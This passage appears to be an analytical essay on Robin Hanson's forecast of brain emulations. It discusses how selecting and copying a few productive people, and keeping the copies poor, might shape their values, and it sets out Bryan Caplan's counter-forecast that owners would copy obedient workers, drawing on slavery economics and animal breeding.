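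On this evidence, copying productive people would probably spread diligence and a liking for order, but it would not by itself produce the strongly conservative culture that Hanson describes. He relies on poverty to explain that culture.

### Foragers and farmers

Hanson's second argument starts about ten thousand years ago, when people began farming. Foragers, as he describes them, moved around, shared food, worked fewer hours, discussed decisions as a group and resented anyone who gave orders. Farming required people to stay put, do tedious work for a distant harvest, defend their land and accept rulers. In *Two Types of People*, Hanson asks readers to compare two unnamed groups in the society around them, then identifies the groups as foragers and farmers. He thinks the first resembles modern liberals and the second traditional conservatives.

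Since farming life did not come naturally to foragers, communities had to push people into it. They did this with religion, honour, shame and pressure to conform. Industry then made people rich, and Hanson thinks the pressure weakened because people with money could safely ignore it. A farmhand might go hungry if he offended his village, whereas an office worker can fall out with her relatives and move to another city. Over the last few centuries people have drifted back towards leisure, travel, sexual freedom and dislike of authority. School and the workplace are exceptions, because industry needs people to put up with being ranked and given orders.

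Emulations on near-subsistence pay would again be unable to resist social pressure, so Hanson expects a return to farming values such as honour, order and religion. He also expects more respect for hierarchy and less interest in sharing and consensus, though attitudes to sex would stay closer to those of foragers. He thinks the methods of farming societies could be reused. Rituals and stories once helped people give up roaming to farm, and similar ones might help emulations accept that a copy will end after an hour.

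Other writers have reached similar conclusions about the past. The historian Ian Morris (2015) argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that societies adapt their values to the way they make their living. Patheos' *The Brexit, the farmer, and the forager* quotes an account of child-rearing in which foraging societies need adults with initiative, while agricultural societies train children to be responsible and obey their seniors.

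Morris and Hanson agree only partly about foragers, however. *'Foragers, farmers and fossil fulels' by Ian Morris* (gaddeswarup, 2017) reproduces a summary by the economist Alberto Bisin, in which Morris finds foragers egalitarian but relatively favourable to settling conflicts by violence. Hanson describes foragers as less comfortable with war. Perhaps they disliked organised war but not fights with neighbours. The word "farmer" doesn't specify which kind of violence emulations would come to accept, so a forecaster would still have to decide. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor hoped to use Morris's theory to predict how values would change after the next big revolution, but could not work out how to apply it to new situations.

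Hanson acknowledged a more basic problem in an early post on the theory, writing that it had "a gaping hole" because it was far from obvious why wealth should weaken the pressure to act like a farmer. Rich farmers could have spent their money on becoming even more like farmers, with stricter households and grander temples. In a reply to the theory, Razib Khan gives the example of Saudi Arabia, which could afford to keep women out of work and employ drivers for them because it was rich. If it became poor, it would have no surplus to pay its religious police and poorer families would need the women's wages, so daily life would become less strict.

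### What surveys of values show

Hanson says that the difference between foragers and farmers matches a difference between rich and poor countries in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, authority and politics. Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker's 2000 study of 65 societies, which used these surveys, supports this broad pattern. They found that economic development went with a shift from absolute rules and religious authority towards tolerance, trust and participation. They also found that countries with a Protestant, Orthodox or Confucian past still differed after accounting for wealth, and that the United States was much more religious than its income would suggest.

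To test Hanson's forecast, we would want to see rich people become poor. The collapse of the Soviet Union came fairly close. Inglehart and Baker found that as incomes fell in Russia and several neighbouring countries, people put more weight on survival and less on self-expression. This supports Hanson's view that the drift towards liberal values can reverse within a lifetime. But people there also lost their political system, their savings and often their physical security at the same time, so we can't tell from the surveys how much of the change low income alone caused.

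Averages for countries are also a poor guide to individuals. Nunn (2022), drawing on earlier research, notes that values usually vary much more within a group than between groups. A clan's founder is one person, and a company chooses her for reasons that have little to do with how typical she is of her country. If she came from Denmark, we could guess that she was probably not very religious, but she might be a pastor, and a wrong guess would matter a great deal if there were a billion copies of her.

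### Caplan's objection

In his Econlib review of the book, Bryan Caplan disputes the link between wealth and liberalism, saying there is almost no correlation between income and conservatism. He argues that, on the usual definitions, rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social issues but more conservative on economic ones. He thinks that if Hanson meant something else by "conservative", he should have told readers.

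Part of the disagreement arises because some comparisons are between people and others are between states. A reader of Hanson's blog cited the statistician Andrew Gelman's book *Red State, Blue State, Rich State, Poor State*, which finds that richer Americans tend to be more conservative while richer states tend to be more liberal. Both can be true if, for example, the average conservatism score in a poor state is 55 for poor people and 65 for rich people, and in a rich state it is 40 and 45. The rich are more conservative within each state, but the rich state is more liberal overall. If we pooled everybody, the two patterns could cancel and leave no correlation between income and conservatism.

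The comparison between whole societies seems closer to Hanson's scenario, because nearly all emulations would be poor, so the near-zero correlation among individuals does not refute him. He makes a related point about status in the book, that poverty would hurt less if most of one's neighbours were also poor.

Caplan's distinction between social and economic views is a stronger objection. If the rich are socially liberal and economically conservative, then poverty should make people more socially conservative and less economically conservative. Poor emulations would return to religion and order, as Hanson says, but they might also want more redistribution, whereas Hanson expects them to value sharing less. In his list of farming values, he treats all these attitudes as going together, but researchers on political attitudes have repeatedly found that people combine left-wing and right-wing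 views, and that a single scale doesn't capture how people differ.

Caplan also doubts that people have changed as much as Hanson thinks. He finds characters in Shakespeare and ancient Roman histories at least as believable as modern ones. This shows that we can understand people from farming societies. But Hanson's argument only requires that their values differed from ours, and we can understand King Lear's demand for deference without wanting to live under it.

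### Poverty without hunger

Hanson predicts an unusual kind of poverty. In a passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson says that poor emulations need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or sudden unexpected death. They would spend their free time in beautiful, comfortable virtual places where nobody could physically attack them, and could look forward to a comfortable retirement. Caplan doubts that owners would be so kind if they could motivate workers with threats. No farming society has ever been poor in this way, so we have to ask which aspects of poverty made farmers behave as they did.

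If it was weakness under social pressure, then emulations would probably feel it too. Farah, the contract lawyer who has 2 a day left after her running costs, has no savings to live on if her team and clients shun her. Her employer or her congregation could make her conform without causing her pain. Hanson relied on this explanation in his interview with Fitch, and he also expects the emulation economy to use more punishment at work.

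If it was fear, the prediction is less clear. Seven years after first exploring the theory, Hanson published a revised version in which people switch between two ways of dealing with one another, some sooner than others. When they feel safe, they settle things through open discussion, tolerate dissent, and become more playful and artistic. When famine or enemies threaten, they rely on strength and close allies, demand loyalty, and become suspicious of anyone who is different.

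Emulations' surroundings would look safer than any place people have ever lived, which should make them more like foragers. But they would also have reason to fear thieves who could steal and enslave a copy, and competitors who could make their skills worthless within weeks. It is unclear whether these threats would affect the mind as famine did, since human brains evolved responses to hunger but presumably not to a fall in the market price of a skill.

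Graduate students in rich countries are roughly comparable to emulations. Many live on little money and work long hours in physical safety, and they are not known for valuing hierarchy. But they usually expect to earn more later, and emulations on permanent subsistence pay would not.

### When selection and poverty pull apart

Hanson's two arguments agree about work, since employers would copy hard workers and low pay would keep them working. They conflict over many other values, because the most productive people today come largely from rich, liberal societies. These societies have the universities and companies where talented people can build a record, and they attract ambitious people from elsewhere. A company that scanned the 1,000 best engineers, lawyers and managers would get many people who had moved far from home, thought little of inherited rank and seldom went to church. Hanson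 remarks in *Two Types of People* that hereditary elites in farming societies acted more like foragers. If emulations are as elite as he says, employers would fill a poor society with the kind of people who have been least like farmers.

Whether low pay could change these values depends partly on whether values follow present income or childhood conditions. When he first set out the theory, Hanson suggested that people who grew up richer would favour the politics of the rich. Among biological humans, a long period of poverty eventually produces a generation that has known nothing else. Emulations might never have such a generation, even if they stayed poor as adults, because every new copy of a scanned adult remembers the same prosperous childhood. Hanson expects that even once companies begin raising children as emulations, they will raise few and spend a great deal on them, because a successful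 child could become millions of workers.

On the other hand, emulations would have a lot of time to change. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two, but emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as a thousand years or more. Workers would become inflexible and retire after a few subjective centuries at most, and younger copies would join teams whose customs had already adapted to poverty. A copy with liberal views might join a team where everyone prayed before work and have no other job to go to.

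Selection among the clans could also do what adaptation did not. Suppose that only 200 of the 1,000 original people were devout, that all clans began at the same size, and that religion really did make it easier to accept short-lived copies. If the devout clans doubled 11 times for every 10 doublings of the others, they would catch up after the others had doubled 20 times:

devout ÷ others = (200 × 2²²) ÷ (800 × 2²⁰) = 1

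At the monthly doubling time Hanson uses in the book, this would take 20 months, most of the era he predicts. With a smaller advantage, the devout would still be a minority when the era ended, unless poverty had led some of the others to become devout by then.

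## How far a thousand people's values could differ from humanity's

Suppose companies could find the 1,000 most productive of the world's 8 billion people and copied only them. We can estimate how far those people's values would differ from everyone else's with a formula from animal breeding. The calculation is only an illustration, not part of Hanson's forecast. It covers only the effect of choosing whom to copy, before poverty or mind tweaks change any of them.

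### How far the average would move

A dairy breeder may rank animals by milk yield and breed only from the best. The selection intensity is how far the chosen animals' average yield is above the herd's, in standard deviations. If yields are normally distributed, it depends only on the fraction chosen. Choosing the best tenth gives an intensity of about 1.8. Choosing the top 1,000 people out of 8 billion, or one in 8 million, on a normally distributed trait gives about 5.3.

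Any value that correlates with productivity will shift too:

shift in the value = correlation with productivity × selection intensity

Breeders call this a correlated response. *Development of a health subindex for genetic selection of bulls and cows* uses the same reasoning to predict that Canadian cows would also stay in the herd longer if farmers chose bulls for health. Breeders get a smaller response than the formula gives because calves inherit only part of what made their parents exceptional, while a copy of an emulation keeps all of it.

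The last column of the table covers an attitude held by the half of humanity who score above average on the value in question.

| Correlation with productivity | Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Share of clans with the attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 99.9% |

If the correlation is negative, the shares reverse, so at −0.2 only 14 per cent of clans would have the attitude.

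The bottom row is probably unrealistic, since even intelligence correlates with job performance at only about 0.3. At the correlation of 0.08 estimated for valuing security, only about two thirds of clans would have the attitude. Selection this extreme can turn an evenly divided humanity into a population with a clear majority, but near-unanimity requires a fairly strong correlation.

### Where variety would be lost

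If a value had a correlation of 0.2 with productivity, the clans would differ on it almost as much as people do now. Its standard deviation would fall by only about 2 per cent, because productivity accounts for 4 per cent of its variation and selection doesn't affect the rest. About 140 of the 1,000 clans would still reject the majority attitude.

The change is much larger for people with unusual values. The 2.5% of people who score lowest on the value number 200 million worldwide, but they would supply only about one of the 1,000 clans. The 2.5% who score highest would supply about 180.

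Some convictions are also so rare that a group of 1,000 people will probably miss them by chance. If one person in 10,000 holds a conviction, and it has nothing to do with productivity, the chance that none of the 1,000 holds it is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

That conviction would be held by 800,000 biological humans, about twice the number of Quakers. If there were 10,000 convictions this rare, only about 950 would be present in the emulation population. Each of those would be at least ten times as common as before, because even one clan in 1,000 is ten times the original share.

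Biologists see this "founder effect" when a few animals start a new population. *Maintenance of Genetic Diversity in an Introduced Island Population of Guanacos* simulated what happened when people took a small group of guanacos, relatives of the llama, to one of the Falkland Islands. When a population of 10,000 shrank to 15 animals, the average number of variants of each gene studied fell by about 29 per cent, from 12.8 to 9.1. The chance that two randomly drawn copies of a gene would differ fell by only 3.5 per cent, so that figure alone would understate the loss of variants.

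Rare variants can matter a great deal later. Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman (2024), in *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?*, give the example of captive birds that conservationists release into the wild. If 1 per cent of the birds' copies of a gene are a variant that greatly improves flight endurance, the variant makes almost no difference to the flock at first. After many generations, though, a flock that has it will fly further than one that lost it in captivity. A rare moral conviction could also become important later, if it turned out to be the right one for circumstances that nobody had yet met.

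The comparison makes the loss look more permanent than it would be. A lost gene variant returns only through mutation or from another population, whereas an emulation could read what the Quakers wrote and be persuaded. Emulations could also still argue with biological humans. But an idea found only in books has less influence than one with living advocates, and some convictions may depend more on temperament or upbringing than on argument.

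The number of people copied affects rare convictions much more than the average. If companies copied a million people instead of 1,000, the selection intensity would fall only from 5.3 to 3.9, and 79 per cent of clans would hold the majority attitude instead of 86 per cent. But a conviction held by one person in 10,000 would almost certainly survive, in about 100 clans. Hanson briefly considers a world with many more viable clans as a variation on his main scenario.

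### Large and small clans

So far each clan has counted equally, but some would be much larger than others. Suppose their sizes follow Zipf's law, a pattern common among cities and firms, in which the second-largest is half the size of the largest, the third a third of the size, and so on. The largest of 1,000 clans would then contain 13 per cent of all emulations, the ten largest 39 per cent, and the smallest 500 only 9 per cent.

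Breeders summarise this kind of inequality with the effective number of founders, which *Inbreeding and pedigree analysis of the European red dairy cattle* defines as the number of equally contributing founders who would produce the same diversity:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

If the sizes of 1,000 clans follow Zipf's law, two randomly chosen emulations would belong to the same clan about 3 per cent of the time, the same as if there were only about 34 clans of equal size.

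This makes the population's values depend much more on luck. With 1,000 equal clans, the share of emulations who hold the majority attitude would usually be within about one percentage point of 86 per cent. If clan sizes followed Zipf's law, the share could easily be 80 or 92 per cent, depending on what the founders of the largest clans believed. If the founder of the largest clan were a vegetarian, at least 13 per cent of emulations would start out as vegetarians.

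Dairy farming shows that economic selection can concentrate a population in this way. Holsteins are the leading dairy breed and live in more than 150 countries. But *Genomic diversity and population structure analysis of four geographically distinct Holstein cattle* cites estimates that the national herds of six countries, including the United States, lose genetic diversity as fast as ideal populations of only 49 to 127 animals would. It attributes this partly to the overuse of a few top bulls. This could happen without any farmer wanting a uniform breed, because each could buy semen from the best bull available.

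Hanson expects individual occupations to be even more concentrated. In his Overcoming Bias post *The future of inequality*, he cites data on American brands of food and sporting goods. In 83 per cent of the 48 product categories with a clear enough pattern, the leading brands dominated more than Zipf's law would predict. He expects a few clans to dominate each occupation in the same way. In his example, the second-largest competitor is a quarter the size of the largest, and the third is a ninth. The leading clan would then do about 61 per cent of the work, and the occupation would have only as much variety as if two and a half equal clans shared it.

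Hanson thinks that probably no clan would have more than a third of all emulations. But he expects the top clans' share to grow over time because of new mind tweaks, random changes in how much capital each clan owns, and better knowledge of which clans are best at which jobs. The effective number of clans would therefore probably fall over the course of the era.

### Whether the correlations hold among the best

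The formula assumes that a value rises steadily with productivity even among the most productive people, although the measured correlations come from ordinary workers. A liking for order might help a poor lawyer become a good one and make no difference after that. If the relationship levelled off at two standard deviations, a correlation of 0.2 would shift the average by only 0.4 standard deviations, and about 66 per cent of clans would hold the majority attitude. The relationship could also get stronger at the top, if the very best people in most fields share some obsession that hardly matters among average workers.

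Hanson points out that most human abilities have thicker tails than a normal distribution, so the best people are further ahead than the formula assumes. Their values need not differ more from humanity's as a result. If the best lawyer is ten times as productive as the median lawyer rather than five, she still has the same values.

A correlation can also depend on the conditions in which it was measured. Dairy cows became less fertile during the decades when breeders selected mainly for milk. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* describes a debate over whether high yield and low fertility were genetically linked or breeders had simply neglected fertility. Its own estimates of the correlation were close to zero, although several earlier studies had found that higher yields went with lower fertility. It suggests that differences in herd management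 may explain some of the disagreement. Emulations raise the same difficulty, since early risers, for example, may do well only because offices open at nine.

Repeated selection can also weaken a correlation. *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* found in a simulation of cattle that the correlation between milk yield and fertility fell from about 0.65 to 0.34 over 50 generations, even though every gene involved improved both traits. Choosing the first people to scan would not have this problem, since it is a single round of selection. But a forecaster shouldn't keep applying today's correlations to later rounds of copying and editing.

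Companies would also have to choose people by their records, since they cannot observe productivity directly. If records were unbiased and had a correlation of 0.8 with true productivity, the shift for a value with a correlation of 0.2 with productivity would fall from 1.1 to about 0.9. But records are biased. If teachers and managers give better reports to people who agree with them, companies would select for that agreement, whether or not it made anyone more productive.

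### Different jobs, different people

The calculation treats productivity as a single quantity, which implies that the best lawyer would also be the best plumber. Companies would actually look for the best people in each trade, and opposite values may help in different trades. Suppose that caution correlates with productivity at 0.2 in half of the trades, such as auditing, and at −0.2 in the other half, such as sales. If companies chose 500 people for each half, the auditors would be about 1.1 standard deviations more cautious than average and the salespeople about 1.1 less. The emulations' average caution would match humanity's, but its standard deviation would be almost one and a half times as large.

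Selection across many trades shifts the average only for values that help in most of them. Diligence probably does, but it is much harder to say whether views on art or animal welfare would. With only 1,000 founders, though, having many trades would do little to preserve rare convictions. Values would also vary mostly between occupations, so a cautious auditor might rarely work with anyone who was not cautious.

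### Who is scanned first

No company could choose freely from 8 billion people. Hanson notes that age limits would reduce the pool. But even if only one person in 20 were a suitable age, the selection intensity would fall only from 5.3 to 4.8. A smaller pool would matter much more if its members already had unusual values.

Suppose a million people volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain, and companies choose the most productive 1,000 of them. Suppose also that half of humanity believes a copy could never be the same person, but only a tenth of the volunteers do. Even if this belief were somehow correlated with productivity at 0.2, only about 27 per cent of the clans would hold it. The decision to volunteer would therefore influence the clans' beliefs more than the competition for jobs would.

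If the first people scanned were the cryonics patients Hanson had in mind in 1994, they might not be volunteers in the usual sense. Bayesian Investor's *Will young ems be created?* (2016) adds that such people are legally dead, so many of the rules that protect living subjects do not apply to them. Some might be children, although cryonics organisations would probably want some form of consent from the parents. People who arrange to have themselves or their children frozen are a tiny, unusual minority, and presumably care more than most about surviving death.

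How much this would matter depends on how long the first clans kept their lead. If copies of the first three dozen people filled nearly every job, as Hanson thought possible in 1994, and the sizes of their clans followed Zipf's law, the population would be only as varied as one made up of about 11 equal clans. There would be about a 70 per cent chance that none of the three dozen held a conviction found in one person in 100. Hanson argued that delaying the technology would increase the lead, because computers would be cheaper by then, so the first emulations could run faster and make more copies before other emulations arrived.

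History gives some reason to expect a smaller lead. In the post on inequality, Overcoming Bias argues that early adopters gained less from each successive economic revolution, partly because people became better at sharing information and latecomers could learn from those who went first. But a person who is scanned late cannot easily copy a rival's thousand years of experience the way a latecomer to farming could copy a neighbour's methods. An early clan's lead would probably last longest in trades that take a long time to learn.

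If the first people have such an advantage, someone might want to choose them for their character. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy propose a way to do this in *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018). They expect an emulation to become more intelligent than any human, and compare choosing whom to emulate with choosing a god. Their candidates would be informed volunteers aged 21 to 65, from anywhere in the world. They want people who are compassionate, averse to conflict and optimistic about humanity, and who care about everyone's welfare as well as that of people close to them. They would exclude the researchers and their relatives, and anyone with a serious brain injury, one of several psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for a violent crime.

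Applicants would first fill in a form and write a short essay, then take a set of personality tests that the researchers had made rather long and tedious to put off people who were not very interested. The finalists would live with one another and the research team for as long as the project could afford. Feygin and colleagues would like to emulate several people from different cultures at once, preferably a team of AI safety researchers who could work on safeguards before anyone else was emulated.

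Choosing people directly for a value is much more effective than hoping it comes with productivity. Suppose the researchers kept the 1 per cent of applicants who scored highest on a test of benevolence, and the test had a correlation of 0.5 with real benevolence. Those people would average about 1.3 standard deviations more benevolent than the applicants as a whole. Choosing one person in 8 million for productivity shifted the value by only 1.1 standard deviations, given a correlation of 0.2 between the two.

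The proposal would also make the founders less representative in some respects. Feygin and colleagues prefer people who care little about tradition, because earlier research linked traditional values to lower life satisfaction. A group from a dozen countries could therefore include nobody who thinks customs deserve respect because they are old. Hanson, by contrast, expects a population more religious and traditional than we are. The founders Feygin and colleagues favour would shape that population only if they were also very good at paid work or started early enough that better workers could not catch up.

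## Caplan's forecast: copies chosen for obedience

Feygin and colleagues would choose founders for their benevolence, but the people who pay for the first scans might prefer obedient workers, as Bryan Caplan expects. In his Econlib review of *The Age of Em*, he asked why companies would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, whom he described as "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He and Hanson, his colleague at George Mason University, argued about this on their blogs through the summer of 2016.

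### Caplan's argument

That July, Caplan argued that most people would not see an emulation as human, because human sympathy evolved mainly to help people cooperate with one another, and that the law would reflect their view. At first, biological humans would also decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. With no moral or legal barrier, they would do whatever paid best, which could include slavery.

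Caplan sees only one selfish reason for an owner not to rely on threats, which is that the owner may not know what a worker can do. His earlier reply to Hanson gives the example of an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output, and who would then have to kill 90 per cent of the workers. Owners with poor information therefore offer rewards as well. Copying would solve this problem. An owner could start three dozen copies of a lawyer, threaten them all with death, and find that they draft between nine and eleven contracts a day. He could then demand nine from every later copy and rarely have to punish anyone.

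Obedient people would be even cheaper to control. Caplan says docile slaves are more profitable because the owner spends nothing on frightening them, and notes that slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason. He doesn't expect owners to lose control later. Kind treatment would cost more as the number of emulations grew, and workers chosen for docility would be unlikely to organise a revolt.

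Caplan also doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he thinks this future would be very good, with biological humans rich and nobody suffering. His prediction about whom owners would copy requires only that owners care more about profit than about their workers and that the legal system lets them act accordingly, so it doesn't depend on whether emulations are conscious.

### How much of Hanson's forecast would survive

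Hanson predicts how emulations would behave from how ordinary people behave in similar situations. If owners copied only very unusual people, many of these analogies would fail. Caplan (2016) estimated that at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's book would then be wrong, and Hanson challenged him to check five random pages.

Caplan published the results as *Hanson's Predictions*, his fullest description of what obedient emulations would value. They would identify with their owners' interests. Doing a bad job would upset them more than anything that happened in their own lives. They would seldom disagree with one another, never make excuses, and have no reason to form clans. They would own nothing, so biological humans would keep all the wealth.

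Caplan lowered his estimate of how much of the book was wrong to 80 per cent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted that Caplan had rejected 12 (63 per cent) of the 19 claims he had clearly judged. Six of those rejections rested on Caplan's view that emulations would be robot-like. Without those six, he would have rejected just under a third of the 19 claims.

Hanson accepts that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today. He points out in *Caplan on Age of Em* that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we can still understand those men by comparing them with ourselves. The same comparison would fail for emulations only if obedience left no room for an ordinary personality, and Caplan gives little reason to expect that. For example, an emulation of a butler who had never refused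 an order would still have friends, opinions and memories of school.

### Whether owning emulations would pay

Hanson's first objection was that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong. His review of the economics literature, *The Future of Slavery*, put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South, and about 0.3 per cent of the world today. The economist Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected the American figure in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, noting that slaves made up at least 25 per cent of the population in the Southern states, and 57 per cent in South Carolina.

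These percentages are a poor guide to emulations anyway, because slaveholders had to capture, buy or raise every slave. Hanson concedes in the same review that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill every job for which slavery was profitable. The number of such jobs therefore matters more than the percentages.

His second objection, which he also made in the io9 interview, is that low wages leave an owner little to gain from enslaving workers. Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* quotes the economist Paul Krugman on Russian serfdom, which developed mainly in the sixteenth century, after gunpowder opened the steppe to settlement. Land became plentiful and workers scarce, so landowners would have had to pay free peasants well, and they bound them to the land instead. In crowded western Europe, where a free labourer cost little more than his food, serfdom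 had faded by 1300. The theory does not explain why serfdom did not return to England when the Black Death later made labour scarce there.

Suppose an emulated lawyer costs 10 a day to run, supervising a slave costs another 1, and a slave produces a tenth less than a free worker. If free lawyers earn 100 a day, a slave produces 90 and the owner makes a profit of 79. If they earn 12, as Farah did, a slave produces 10.8 and the owner loses 0.2.

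But if threats made a slave produce a tenth more, the owner would make 2.2 a day even at the low wage, and could undercut Farah. An equally able lawyer who needed no supervision and wanted nothing for herself would bring in 2 a day for her owner, who could also undercut Farah. Low wages remove the profit from keeping a worker's pay, but not the profit from making her work harder or from owning someone who asks for nothing. With margins this thin, a small difference in output would decide which kind of worker took over the trade.

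Another objection is that few people would agree to be copied into slavery, and Hanson expects that some emulations could veto copies of themselves. But a veto is a legal right, and Caplan's forecast assumes that emulations would have no legal rights. Hanson's stronger objection, in *Caplan Debate Status*, is that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned would therefore either be volunteers who regard emulations as people and expect decent treatment, or be killed against their will.

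That would protect the first emulations only as long as someone enforced the promises made to them. Owners might also find volunteers who did not need such promises. Matt Cederholm, a reader of Caplan's post, suggested copying people who enjoy serving others. A dying man might sell his scan to support his family and not care what happened to the copy. Copies of one capable volunteer could be enough to staff a whole trade.

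The premise about sympathy is the hardest to test. Caplan expects people to treat emulations worse than animals, and more like characters in video games. His evidence is the television series *The Twilight Zone*, in which characters change their attitude as soon as they learn that someone is a machine. Surveys of attitudes to existing software give weak evidence against this. In 2024 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that about two thirds of 300 Americans attributed at least some subjective experience to ChatGPT, though many of them presumably kept using it as a tool. An emulation might get more sympathy, since it would remember its children and could ask for a lawyer.

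### What coercion achieves in different kinds of work

Caplan and Hanson agree that the outcome depends on who produces more. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that threats suit work that needs effort, while rewards suit work that needs care. A frightened labourer digs faster but makes more mistakes, and if he tends vines or machinery, he can do expensive damage that nobody traces to him.

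Hanson's review in *The Future of Slavery* fits this pattern. Owners closely controlled slaves who rowed galleys, dug silver or picked cotton, and frequently inflicted pain on them. Slaves who worked in households or did complex jobs had more freedom to decide how to work, and could often keep some earnings. In Southern cities, slaves commonly paid their owners a fixed sum plus a share of their income, an arrangement much closer to a debt.

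The best-known numbers come from the American South. Robert Fogel estimated in 1989 that plantations which organised slaves into closely supervised gangs got about 39 per cent more output than free farms from the same land, labour and capital. Small slave farms without gangs had no such advantage. Critics including Paul David and Gavin Wright argued that Fogel's method credited slavery with the effects of good cotton land and an exceptional harvest in 1859–60. Still, planters seem to have struggled to get free people to work in gangs at any wage they could afford. A blog post, Slavery Remembrance Day's *output inefficiency* (2019), notes that plantations run with wage labour were very rare even after emancipation, that nearly three quarters of slaves worked on plantations, and that slaves and free workers competed closely in skilled crafts and factories.

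Slavery was inefficient for society as a whole despite its high output. The historian Jeffrey Hummel, counting the leisure and choice that slaves lost, estimates a net annual loss to the Southern economy of between $38 million and $176 million, according to Econlib's *Jeff Hummel on the Wealth of Slaves and Slave Owners*. Slaveholders gained less money than slaves lost in welfare. But an owner deciding which emulations to copy would look at his own profit, so a loss that fell on the workers would not stop him.

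If slaves lose more from slavery than owners gain, both could benefit from the slave borrowing money to buy her freedom. Hanson treats such deals as one of the normal ways that slavery turns into debt. Among emulations, these deals could also sort workers by their values, since those who most wanted to be free would buy their way out and those who remained would mostly be copies of people who minded slavery less.

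Most jobs in Hanson's forecast are more like a lawyer's than a cotton picker's, which supports his side of the argument. Caplan answers that terror also works for complex tasks if workers cannot quit. His main example is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists feared execution and produced a bomb quickly. He grants that slaves in Soviet and Nazi camps produced little, but says the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

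The Soviet nuclear programme is a less convincing example than it looks, because it is hard to tell how much fear contributed to its success. Its scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949, about four years after Stalin made the project a priority, but spies had given them the American design. The state also rewarded successful scientists with prizes, houses and cars.

The example also suggests that owners who could coerce brilliant people would have less need to look for obedient ones. The Soviet state recruited physicists for their ability and tolerated considerable independence. Pyotr Kapitsa left the project after quarrelling with its chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, became the country's most famous dissident. If terror works as well as Caplan thinks, a slave population could consist of copies of Sakharov, with all his convictions,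 and obedient values would spread only where coercion was expensive or unreliable.

Coercion would be unreliable if owners could not watch their workers. Peter McCluskey replied to Caplan that a biological human who checked on emulations once a day would see typical workers only once every three or four years of the workers' subjective time. He compared the workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. A fast manager might work for millennia between inspections. Owners could use other emulations as overseers, but would then have to trust the overseers. The difficulty of supervision makes punishment less practical, which undermines Caplan's argument about threats. It also makes trustworthy workers more valuable, so owners would still have a reason to select for loyalty.

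### Whether obedient people do better work

Hanson found no data on whether buyers paid more for docile slaves, but he found that personality researchers group docility with submissiveness and dependence. People with these traits tend to be more neurotic, somewhat more agreeable and less open to experience. Of these tendencies, only agreeableness is likely to help an employer.

Agreeableness may even be a handicap in jobs where workers make their own decisions. In 1993 Murray Barrick and Michael Mount studied 146 managers and found that conscientious ones got better ratings, especially in jobs that gave them a lot of freedom. In those jobs, more agreeable managers got worse ratings. In 2010 Jeffrey Thomas and colleagues combined 103 samples of employees and found that people who took the initiative tended to perform better.

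Hanson makes a similar point about single-minded workers in *Alexander on Age of Em*. People who take breaks get more done, and the benefit does not seem to depend much on motivation. People whose minds wander can notice problems that nobody asked about. An employee who does only the task in front of her often loses out to one who also builds good relations with colleagues.

Caplan would reply that the people in these studies were all free to quit. An employer today cannot punish a brilliant but difficult manager very much, so the studies don't measure how she would perform if he could punish her severely. They are better evidence on whether obedience itself is useful, because a lawyer ordered to draft a contract must still work out which clause will cause trouble in ten years.

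Selecting for other traits might also select for some obedience. In 2015 Laurent Bègue and colleagues described the personalities of 66 people who had taken part in a French version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, staged as a television game show. The more conscientious and agreeable participants had given what they believed were stronger electric shocks. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a company that chose conscientious, agreeable workers could end up with ones who seldom refuse an order.

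We can estimate what it would cost an owner to insist on obedience. Suppose obedience has no correlation with ability, and the owner considers only the most obedient tenth of humanity. He would choose his 1,000 workers from 800 million people instead of 8 billion, and their average ability would fall from about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean to 4.9. With the spread of productivity that Hanson inferred from wages, in which one standard deviation is worth about 0.235 on a logarithmic scale:

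relative output = e^(−0.235 × 0.43) ≈ 0.90

The workers would produce about 10 per cent less. They would produce about 19 per cent less if the owner insisted on the most obedient 1 per cent, and about 38 per cent less if the owner insisted on the most obedient person in 10,000. A modest preference for obedience could therefore pay for itself by saving on supervision, but extreme obedience would be profitable only if less docile workers were extremely troublesome. Hanson argues in *My Caplan Turing Test* that slavery is at a disadvantage either way, because the owner bears the cost of frequent rebellions or of workers who lack initiative.

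If the owners in Caplan's forecast could add obedience afterwards with a mind tweak or harsh training, they would not need to find obedience and ability in the same person. Hanson also suggests, on Caplan's behalf, that people might make emulations extremely docile because they enjoy dominating them, even if this reduced output somewhat. Caplan rejects this and says profit is enough to explain the docility. Competition would tend to eliminate owners who gave up a fifth of their output for the pleasure of being obeyed.

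### What breeding for tameness can tell us

Caplan compares docile emulations to farm animals, which people have bred to be easy to handle. In the most famous experiment of this kind, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. He began with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In each generation, his team bred from no more than about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females, choosing those least afraid of people and least aggressive towards them.

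Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and continued it after his death, published the results in 1999. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups were in the tamest class, those that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. That share rose to 35 per cent by the twentieth generation and 70 to 80 per cent by the late 1990s. Trut estimated that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the differences in how foxes reacted to people.

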